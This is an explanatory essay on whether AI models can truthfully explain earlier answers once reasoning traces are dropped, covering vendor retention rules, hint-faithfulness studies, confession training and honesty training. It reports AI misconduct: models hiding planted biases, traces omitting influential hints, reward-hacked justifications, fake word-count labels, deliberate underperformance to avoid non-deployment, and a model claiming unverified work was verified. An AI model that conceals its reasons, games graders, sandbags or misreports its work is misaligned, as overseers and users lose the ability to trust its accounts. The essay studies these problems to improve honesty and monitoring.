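Most of the other replies gave a different reason, for example that the list focused on work from later in the century. In the published transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 clearly still had access to the planted text. Its new trace refers to the decision to exclude Einstein out of resentment towards humanity, then continues, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias."

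The experiment did not include a condition in which the software deleted the trace, but these figures allow a rough guess at the result. The models would have seen only a list without Einstein, and could have named the planted reason only by luck. If such lucky guesses are rare, the disclosure rates roughly equal the increase in true explanations from keeping the trace. That increase would be about 70 percentage points for Qwen3-235B with a plausible reason, but only one point for Qwen3-8B with an extreme reason.

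Qwen3-235B disclosed a plausible reason four times as often as an extreme one. Memory can't explain this difference between the two columns, because the model had the same kind of record in both cases. Something in its training seems to make it less likely to repeat the extreme reason, and retaining the trace doesn't change that. The plausible column is probably more representative of everyday questions, because few people would object to a model subtracting 17 from 425.

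The experiment may overstate how secretive the models are. In the published transcripts, the instructions said that the model's thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission, which a model could take as a hint not to reveal it. Hao and colleagues also say at one point that they asked the follow-up question only if the item was missing, but they report replies for all 30,000 samples. If they asked every time, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission that hadn't happened, and its disclosure rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% among the lists that did leave the item out.

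### What the trace leaves out

Even a model that repeats its trace accurately can give a false explanation, because the trace may omit what determined the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the correct answer. The researchers compared the model's answers with and without the hint to confirm that the hint had affected them, then checked whether the trace mentioned it.

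Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Suppose a hint moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer C, and the user then asks why it chose C. In three cases out of four, the retained trace contains an argument for C and no mention of the hint. If the model reports that argument accurately, its account would count as true on the missing test, which scores replies against the trace, but the user would still have the wrong idea of why the model chose C.

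A retained trace can even be the source of a false explanation. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of their traces. Instead, they often wrote a long justification for the wrong answer. A model that reads this justification at the next turn can repeat it as the explanation for its answer, with no indication that it is false.

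Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a written trace. On harder tasks, a model may be unable to hide its real reasoning because it needs to write the steps down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued similarly in its August 2025 reply that traces can be highly informative despite such omissions. A retained trace is better evidence of whether a model did a long calculation than of why it preferred one option to another. The model can hardly try 1,861 divisors without leaving some sign of the work, but it can follow a professor's suggestion without mentioning it.

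Results for newer models are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a keyword search to count how often models acknowledged a hint in the trace and in the visible answer.

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the trace | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

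These percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's. A keyword search can't distinguish "the hint says C, but I should check" from "I chose C because of the hint", which may be why DeepSeek-R1 scores 95.5% here and 39% there. The gap between the two columns is more informative. For gpt-oss-120b, the trace nearly always records that the model noticed the hint, but the answer never does. Once the software drops the trace, the hint remains in the user's question, but the record that the model noticed it is gone. Keeping the trace would preserve that record, though the model would still have to mention in its next answer what it left out of the first.

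OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows that a newer model's traces can be more revealing than its predecessor's on some subjects and less revealing on others. In one test where users suggested an answer to a moral question, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its trace that the suggestion had influenced it, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often argued the question directly without mentioning any influence. This was partly because GPT-5.6 Sol's traces were shorter. On medical questions, however, GPT-5.6 Sol connected its conclusion to the patient's proposed diagnosis more often than GPT-5.5 did. Averaged over all the tests, the two models' traces were about equally useful to a monitor, a second model that reads them to work out what the first one did.

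The card also reports that when its tools failed, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its trace to disclose the failure, but its answer then presented unverified work as finished. If the user later asks what happened, the retained trace gives the model a good reason to correct its answer, because it shows that the model had noted the failure.

Records other than the reasoning can also expose a false claim. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, used inside the company, changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the expected result instead of computing it. The correction relied on the script, which anyone could inspect and which would have existed whether or not the reasoning was retained.

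### Seeing the trace but not repeating it

A model may also have its earlier reasoning in context but be unable to share it. According to Anthropic's documentation, six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, may refuse requests that try to get their internal reasoning into the visible answer. These refusals are labeled "reasoning_extraction". Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 keep their earlier reasoning by default, so missing reasoning doesn't explain their refusals.

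A short, accurate account of the method would often be enough to answer "How did you work that out?" without a copy of the trace. But a user who doubts the account may then say, "Show me exactly what you were thinking when you picked that number." That request is closer to the kind that Anthropic says its models may refuse, and it could also expose an invented account.

The missing test would therefore need to count refusals separately. A reply such as "I can't share my internal reasoning" is neither a false account nor an admission of ignorance, and the model may well have the answer. If a researcher counted refusals as admissions of ignorance, a model that still had its trace could appear to have lost it. If they left refusals out, the remaining replies might come mostly from easy questions, and retention would appear to help more than it does.

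Restrictions on sharing the trace could also encourage a model to substitute a different account of its reasoning. Suppose training penalises a model for quoting its trace but rewards it for giving a helpful explanation. The model could avoid the penalty and earn the reward with a tidy account that leaves out the trace's false starts, or with one that has little connection to the trace. A rater who sees only the conversation can't tell the two apart. No experiment has yet measured how often this happens.

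## Which systems still drop earlier reasoning?

When Transluce tested o3 in spring 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic discarded a model's reasoning at the end of each turn. Anthropic told developers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI kept this rule for longer. According to the June 2026 version of its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, the system kept the visible text from earlier turns and discarded the reasoning. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and began keeping the reasoning by default.

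The table shows what happens to reasoning traces from earlier turns when a developer uses each model through the vendor's programming interface (API) or runs it in the standard format.

| Models | Traces from earlier turns | Rule as of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Dropped | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 family | Retained by default | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Retention available | November 2026 |
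| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos | Retained by default | November 2026 |
| Older Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Dropped by default | November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and later | Retained if the software sends them back | June 2026 |
| gpt-oss | Dropped in the standard format | 2025 |
| GLM-4.7, on one hosting service | Retained if the developer selects this | Undated |

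### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's API has a setting called reasoning.context that controls which reasoning the model can use. The value "current_turn" gives the model only the reasoning from the turn in progress, while "all_turns" adds whatever earlier reasoning is available. If the developer chooses "auto" or leaves the setting out, the model's default applies. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, but it lists only the GPT-5.6 family and GPT-6.1 Sol as accepting "all_turns". Every API response includes the mode that applied, so a developer using Astra can check it.

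OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends "all_turns" when a task's goals and assumptions stay the same from turn to turn, and "current_turn" when the earlier reasoning no longer matters. This advice is sensible for getting work done but doesn't suit process questions. For example, a user might ask for a budget, move on to holiday plans and then ask where a figure in the budget came from. If the application had switched to "current_turn" when the subject changed, it would have dropped the reasoning needed to answer.

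Anthropic's models differ in whether they keep earlier thinking by default, even when they share a version number. Opus 4.5 keeps all of it, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 keep only the thinking from the current turn. Anthropic says developers can override either default.

Some answers also have no reasoning trace to retain. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 don't think before answering unless the developer turns thinking on. Newer Claude models normally have thinking on, but they may skip it for a simple request. If a user later asks how the model reached an answer it gave without thinking, there is no trace to consult, whatever the retention rule.

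### Gemini and the open models

Google sends each Gemini reply with a thought signature, an encrypted form of the model's reasoning, which the developer's software has to return with the next request. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, models from Gemini 3.5 Flash onwards use the reasoning from all previous turns if their signatures are in the conversation. The documentation of *gemini-rust 1.7.1*, an independent programming library for Gemini, describes the earlier behaviour, in which the model had no access to its thoughts from previous turns of an ordinary chat unless developers returned the signatures.

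Software can lose old signatures without anyone noticing. With Gemini 3 models, Google rejects a request that lacks a required signature from the current turn's function calls, but it doesn't check earlier turns. Google's own libraries, used in the standard way, return the signatures automatically, according to *Thought signatures*, the equivalent page for its cloud service. Google's newer interface stores the conversation on its servers by default (*Migrating to the Interactions API*). In that mode, the server also keeps all the thought blocks, according to *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of Google's guide to thinking.

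Whether an open model receives its earlier reasoning depends largely on who runs it. The standard format for gpt-oss removes earlier reasoning traces, but anyone who runs the model can leave them in, as Baldelli and colleagues did for Hangman. Someone chatting with an open model on a website can't tell from its name whether it receives those traces.

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, lets developers choose whether a model receives its reasoning from earlier turns. Under the "preserved" setting, the model receives the reasoning from all of them. Fireworks AI's *Reasoning* gives an example with GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model. A user asks for 15 + 27 and then for 20 × 5, and the model calls a calculator each time. The guide prints the complete input for the last step, which includes the reasoning from both questions.

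The same guide shows inputs for two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax-M2, that also contain an earlier reasoning trace. But in both examples the model has only called a calculator partway through a single turn. Even a system that drops earlier reasoning would normally keep it at that point, so the examples don't show what happens to the trace after the user's next message.

### Why vendors dropped traces

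Dropping reasoning traces saved space in the context window. OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Six traces of 20,000 tokens would nearly fill the 128,000-token context OpenAI gives for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a million-token context could hold 50. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, earlier thinking took up no room because the software had removed it.

Dropping earlier reasoning also saved money. Suppose a chat has ten turns, and the model writes a 5,000-token reasoning trace in each. If the software keeps the traces, the model rereads one at the second turn, two at the third, and so on up to nine at the tenth, for a total of 225,000 extra input tokens. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, writing the traces would have cost 75 cents and rereading them another 68 cents. Anthropic didn't charge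 for earlier thinking that the model couldn't see.

### Why they now retain them

Dropping earlier reasoning can reduce the savings from prompt caching on long tasks. Rereading cached input on Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price, but the discount applies only to input before the first dropped trace.

Suppose an agent has finished a turn that begins with a reasoning trace and contains 100,000 tokens of tool calls and results and 20,000 tokens of reasoning in total. The user then sends another message. At the 2025 prices, the costs would be roughly as follows.

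| | Traces retained | Traces dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the finished turn | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of processing them for the next message | 3.6 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Cost for each message after that | 3.6 cents | 3.0 cents |

The 37.5 cents covers processing the text and storing it again, at $3.75 per million tokens. The shorter context then saves 0.6 cents per message, so dropping the traces saves money overall only if the user sends more than 50 further messages. In a simple chat without tools, much less text follows the dropped trace, so the extra cost is much smaller. Stored computation also expires, after five minutes or an hour at Anthropic. A user who comes back the next day therefore pays full price either way, and keeping the traces then costs more.

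Vendors also expect better work from a model that can build on its earlier reasoning. In *Thinking with multi-turn conversation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer complained that Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to analyse a coding task from scratch at every stage, judging by the summaries of its thoughts. OpenAI says that retaining reasoning in GPT-5.6 improves quality over several turns and makes better use of the cache. Anthropic also cites caching. Neither company lists more truthful answers to questions about the model's process among the benefits, so if retention does make explanations more accurate, that is a by-product.

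### How a trace still disappears

Switching models during a chat can remove earlier reasoning, even if the model retains it by default. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within their own family, so a chat that switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 loses its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's guide is inconsistent about switches within a family. According to one passage, the three GPT-5.6 models can all reuse each other's reasoning, but according to another, the API removes it when a chat switches to a less capable model in the same family.

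When a chat switches between Anthropic models, the earlier reasoning usually carries over only if the new model is more capable. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's thinking on Anthropic's own API, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's. The user may not have asked for the switch, because some applications send easy questions to a cheaper model or turn to a second model when a safety filter stops the first.

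These limits are partly a defence against distillation, the practice of training a new model on the output of an existing one. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, but according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited earlier parts of a conversation could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. On its newest models, Anthropic therefore checks that everything before a piece of reasoning is unchanged since the model wrote that reasoning. The check covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

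Harmless edits also fail this check. Many applications begin every request with instructions to the model, and some include the current time in them. Anthropic warns that every trace in such a conversation will fail, because the time changes with each request. By default, the API then returns an error, which the developer will notice. But developers can choose to have the API drop the affected traces instead and continue the chat. In an application set up this way, the model would never see its reasoning from an earlier turn, even if it retains reasoning by default.

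OpenAI has a similar rule from GPT-6.2 onwards. The API removes a trace if the software inserts or rewrites something before it, such as an old tool result, or if the label that identifies the end user changes between requests. Both companies can report such removals to the developer's software, which needn't tell the user.

Long chats can also lose reasoning traces when the software summarizes a conversation that is about to outgrow the context. Anthropic recommends a simple version that drops all the earlier turns and their thinking, so the next request contains only the summary and the user's new message. It says this works about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads, and that it trains Claude on long tasks this way. Anthropic also offers developers a tool that clears old thinking, oldest first, but leaves the conversation in place.

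Finally, the software may never send the trace back. A developer who manages the history of an OpenAI chat has to return every item the model produced, but can easily save only what appeared on the screen. Claude sometimes returns a trace under a different label because a safety system has redacted it, and a filter that looks only for the usual label will miss it. OpenAI stores individual responses for 30 days by default, so an application that reopens a chat after that from its own copy of the visible messages would supply no reasoning.

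### A chat about three flats

The following made-up chat runs on Anthropic's API and starts with Claude Fable 5.1, which retains its reasoning. The user wants to rent one of three flats. The model rules out flat B in its reasoning because of the commute, then recommends flat A in its reply without mentioning B.

| Turn | What happens | Is the reason for rejecting flat B in the context? |
|---|---|---|
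| 1 | Fable 5.1 recommends flat A | Yes |
| 2 | The user asks for an email to the letting agent, and Fable 5.1 writes it | Yes |
| 3 | The application switches to Opus 5.5, and the user asks, "Why not flat B?" | No |
| 4 | The application switches back to Fable 5.1 | Yes, if the software still sends the trace |
| **5** | **The application replaces the chat with a summary, and the user asks about flat B again** | **No, and it won't return** |

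At turn 3, Opus 5.5 has to explain a choice that a different model made. If flat B has the highest rent, Opus 5.5 may well say that flat B was too expensive. The user can check the rents and will find that flat B's is the highest.

The loss at turn 3 is temporary because Anthropic's API leaves out traces that the current model can't read but includes them again for a later model that can. At turn 4, Fable 5.1 therefore has both the original reason and the false explanation in its context and could correct the mistake.

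From turn 5 onwards, the model no longer has access to its reasons. The visible explanation in the summarized conversation was the rent, so the summary may well preserve that false reason instead of the true one. The chat window could look the same to the user at all five turns.

### Developer interfaces and consumer apps

These rules cover requests that developers send to a model. In ChatGPT, Claude.ai and the Gemini app, the vendor's own software prepares the requests and may use different settings. Anthropic says that Claude.ai and its programming tool Claude Code handle thinking blocks for users, but doesn't specify in its announcement which blocks they keep or when they clear them. It does describe one case in which Claude Code loses reasoning. On some models, if a user switches accounts mid-session, the next response is slower because only the original account, or one linked to it,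 can read the earlier thinking.

OpenAI's and Google's guides are also written for developers, so their defaults may not hold in ChatGPT or the Gemini app. In the Hangman games with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025, Gemini changed its secret word between turns, which is weak evidence that the app had dropped the first trace. But all three models predate the change in their product lines to keeping earlier reasoning. Repeating the games with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 5.5 would help show whether the apps now keep it, as the developer interfaces do.

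## What else can developers and users do about invented explanations?

Few chat app users can choose whether the app keeps earlier reasoning traces, and keeping them doesn't guarantee that the model's explanation will be true. Other measures either preserve information that would otherwise be lost or make the model more likely to disclose what it did or what it can't access.

### Asking while the trace is still there

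The most direct way around a dropped reasoning trace is to ask the model to explain its answer before the software drops the trace. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such method. After the model answers, the software asks it for a report on that answer, called a confession. In the report, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implied ones, and judges whether the answer followed each one. It also notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

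The main difference from an ordinary follow-up question is the training. A separate grader scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the score for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and then admits it keeps any reward it got for cheating and gets another for the admission. Ordinary training may not reward an admission at all, which makes guessing more likely to be rewarded.

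In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model does better by being honest even if it can fool the grader. If a false report gets past the grader half the time, the model still does better by telling the truth as long as the grader accepts honest reports more than half the time. Honest reports of cheating are usually easy to prove, because a model that cheated on a programming test can point to the code that did it. The argument is weaker when a model is asked how it reached an answer. If it reports that it worked out 17 × 25 first, the grader can't check this unless it can read the trace.

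OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, its main reasoning model of 2025, to write confessions, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating and hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. The model would then have failed to confess about one violation in nine if it broke instructions in 40% of its answers, and nearly half if it broke them in only 10%.

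In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its trace that it would only approximate the counts, then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In its confession, it admitted the counts were wrong. The training grader was bad at counting, so it often accepted these labels, and it got worse at spotting bad answers as training went on. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, although an equally weak grader scored them. By the end of training, the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

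According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues found a different problem in a later version. In one test, the instructions said that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After confession training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit.

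The same weakness appeared when Barak and colleagues compared confessions with reasoning traces as evidence for a monitoring model. On tests about the effect of a hint or bias, the monitor often did worse with the confession than with the trace. A confession covers the questions in the report format, so it can miss an influence that nobody thought to ask about.

### Confessions without a trace

OpenAI reports that confessions still work when the model writes no reasoning trace before its answer. A model without a trace can therefore still give a true account of itself if it is trained with a suitable reward. This fits Transluce's view that training partly causes invented accounts.

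But the result doesn't show that a model can report on a trace it has lost. If the model never wrote a trace, the software has removed nothing, so the model can still read everything it wrote and compare its answer with the instructions.

A researcher could test this by requesting confessions before and after deleting the trace. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes such a test. Barak and colleagues say the confessing model had access to all its original reasoning, so their results apply to reports written at the end of a turn. Developers could request a confession at that point and leave it in the conversation, where the model could consult it later. This would add text to every turn and preserve any mistakes in the confession.

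### Training a model to own up

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to make Anthropic's models more honest in general. They used five test settings in which a Claude model often makes false statements. Two used the public version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other three used models that Anthropic had trained to lie about or conceal something. The models normally answered without a reasoning trace.

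The best method was to train the model further on examples of honest replies to questions that invite deception. In one example, a model plays a car mechanic whose instructions tell it to play down serious faults. It assures a driver with grinding brakes that the car is safe. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the model admits that it wasn't. This training raised the average rate of honest replies in the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt telling the model to answer in an "honest-only" mode raised the rate to 65%.

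These methods mainly help when a model withholds something it could reveal. Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, so a lying model already has the truth. In the car example, the reason for the bad advice is in the instructions, which the model can still read. But a model that has lost its trace can't reveal it, and training the model to confess would not restore it.

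The hardest setting was also the one closest to invented explanations. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit biases in the programs that score its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to give made-up reasons for doing so. The model disclosed this tendency in 36% of replies after honesty training, and in 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues found that asking four times with the best honesty prompt produced at least one honest reply about as often as asking the honesty-trained model once. Asking repeatedly helps an investigator who can check each reply, but a user with four conflicting explanations still has to guess which is true.

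A model can also become too willing to confess. In another of the five settings, the researchers had Claude continue its own conversations by writing both the user's next message and its reply. It then admitted a mistake in 77% of the conversations where its maths was wrong, but also in 40% of those where it was right. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* shows the same problem when ChatGPT is asked to look back on advice it had never given, that a start-up should hire a giraffe as its chief executive. An apology is therefore poor evidence that the model did what it is apologising for.

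Training a model to handle dropped traces would need different examples. In some, the user would ask how the model produced an earlier answer, and the model would admit that it can't tell from the conversation. In others, the user would ask the same question while the method was still visible, and the model would report it. Without the second group, the model could learn to say "I can't see my earlier reasoning" even when it can.

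*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest behaviour in a small set of extra parameters, which the software switches off while the model writes its main answer. Confession training changes the parameters that also produce the main answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. Using extra parameters avoids that risk, but it can't recover a deleted reasoning trace.

### Telling the model about the gap

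A developer could also include this in the instructions that open each chat: "You cannot see your reasoning from earlier turns. If someone asks about it, say so, then offer a likely method and label it as a reconstruction." This informs the model of the gap and makes admitting it an acceptable reply. The evidence that this would help is indirect. In the Hangman games of November 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all admitted that they couldn't see a secret word when the researchers asked about it and invited that answer.

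But the instruction has to be true. If the software keeps some traces and drops others, a fixed instruction will sometimes be wrong. The software could instead leave a short marker wherever it removes a trace. The tool-failure experiments by Sethi and colleagues suggest this might help, because models reported a failure far more reliably when the text mentioned it. Developers should check for side effects, since one model almost stopped reasoning when the history contained an empty reasoning block.

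If a model admits that its earlier reasoning is missing and then says what it usually does, that description also needs caution. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in described situations, such as ones that tempt a model to flatter the user. The correlation between their direct answers and their actual behavior was only 0.04. Asking about AI assistants in general raised it to 0.16. The study didn't cover methods of calculation, which may be more regular, but it gives little reason to trust a model's description of its own habits.

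### What OpenAI's guidelines say

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge, capabilities and actions. A false "I ran this in Python" clearly violates this rule. If a full account of an action's side effects would be long, the assistant should summarise it and offer a more detailed audit trail on request. The honesty rule doesn't mention what the assistant should say when someone asks about reasoning it can no longer see.

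The Model Spec also makes it harder for the assistant to answer honestly about its reasoning. Hidden reasoning may be privileged, and the assistant must not disclose privileged content without permission, even in a paraphrase that would let someone reconstruct it. Under the Spec, the assistant should refuse to answer rather than lie, whether by a false statement or a misleading silence. But it should lie in either of these ways rather than reveal confidential information. OpenAI limits this exception to information that someone has explicitly marked as confidential, and expects it to arise very rarely.

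A model that still has its trace may therefore have to decide how much to share. The rule doesn't specify whether the model may give a one-sentence summary, such as "I multiplied 17 by 25 and subtracted 17."

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the version of 18 August 2026 adds a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifies how assistants should handle false premises. Both changes could apply when a user asks what Python printed but no code ran. However, publishing these rules doesn't guarantee that models follow them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a target and says the company doesn't claim its models already meet it perfectly.

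### Records that stay in the conversation

A tool log preserves information without relying on the model's honesty, because the software writes it, not the model. Suppose a café owner uploads 90 days of sales and asks for a typical day's takings. The model runs one short program, which prints the median (the middle value when the days are ranked by takings), and replies with that figure. The owner could answer several later questions by checking the log.

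| Question | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Did you run any code? | Yes, one program and its output |
| Which figures did you use? | The daily totals for all 90 days |
| Did you look for unusually busy days first? | No, the program printed only the median |
| Why did you use the median and not the mean? | Nothing |

The log covers the first three questions because each action passed through the software, but the choice of the median happened in the reasoning.

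The owner can still use the log to rule out some false reasons. If the model now says it chose the median after noticing a few very busy days, the owner can see from the log that the program never showed the model the daily figures. The model may use the median by default, but the owner can't confirm that from the log.

To answer a later question about its reasons, the model has to write them down while it still has them. One sentence in the answer would be enough, such as "I used the median because a few busy days can distort an average." That sentence stays in the conversation, so the model can reread it at any later turn. The private notes in the Hangman tests worked in much the same way.

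Since March 2026, some ChatGPT users have seen a plan of the model's thinking before it starts. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 Thinking can show this plan so that users can change the model's course. Users can also compare the plan with the result, but the plan is written beforehand and may not match what the model does.

A visible note on method preserves a true account after the model's reasoning is dropped, but the note can be false from the start, as o3-mini's assurance in the factoring task was.

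### One question, asked two ways

Suppose a user pastes in a year of electricity bills and asks what they will pay next year. The model answers, "About £1,140." Several messages later, the user asks how it got that figure, and the model says it fitted a trend to the monthly bills in Python. That explanation is plausible, but the reasoning trace may be gone, and the visible answer contains only the number.

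One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* warns that asking a chatbot why it made a recommendation guarantees a lie. That is too strong for a model that still has its trace, and even a reconstruction may happen to be correct. Still, the user would have done better to ask everything at the start:

"Estimate what I'll pay next year. Explain in two sentences how you got the figure, and say whether you ran any code and which numbers you assumed."

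The model might now answer that the bills add up to £1,086 and that it added 5% for higher prices, which gives about £1,140. It might also say that it assumed the 5% and ran no code. The user can add up the bills and check the increase. If the app shows tool use, the user can also confirm that no code ran. A user who expects prices to rise by 3% can use that figure instead and get about £1,119.

The answer still doesn't explain why the model assumed 5%. If the user asks later, "Why did you choose 5%?", the reply may be a reconstruction. "What are the reasons for and against 5%?" is a better question, because the user can judge the arguments without knowing the model's earlier reasoning. The user can also ask the model to redo a calculation and show every step. The new working can confirm or correct the figure, though the model may have used a different method the first time.

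Pressing the model to admit it invented an explanation is less useful, because it may defend a false story or apologise for something it didn't do. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, models were better at spotting false statements in a quoted transcript than at answering a follow-up question about their last reply. A user can do something similar by pasting the exchange into a new chat and asking the model to check the facts. The new chat can test whether £1,140 follows from the bills, but it has no record of how the first chat produced that figure.
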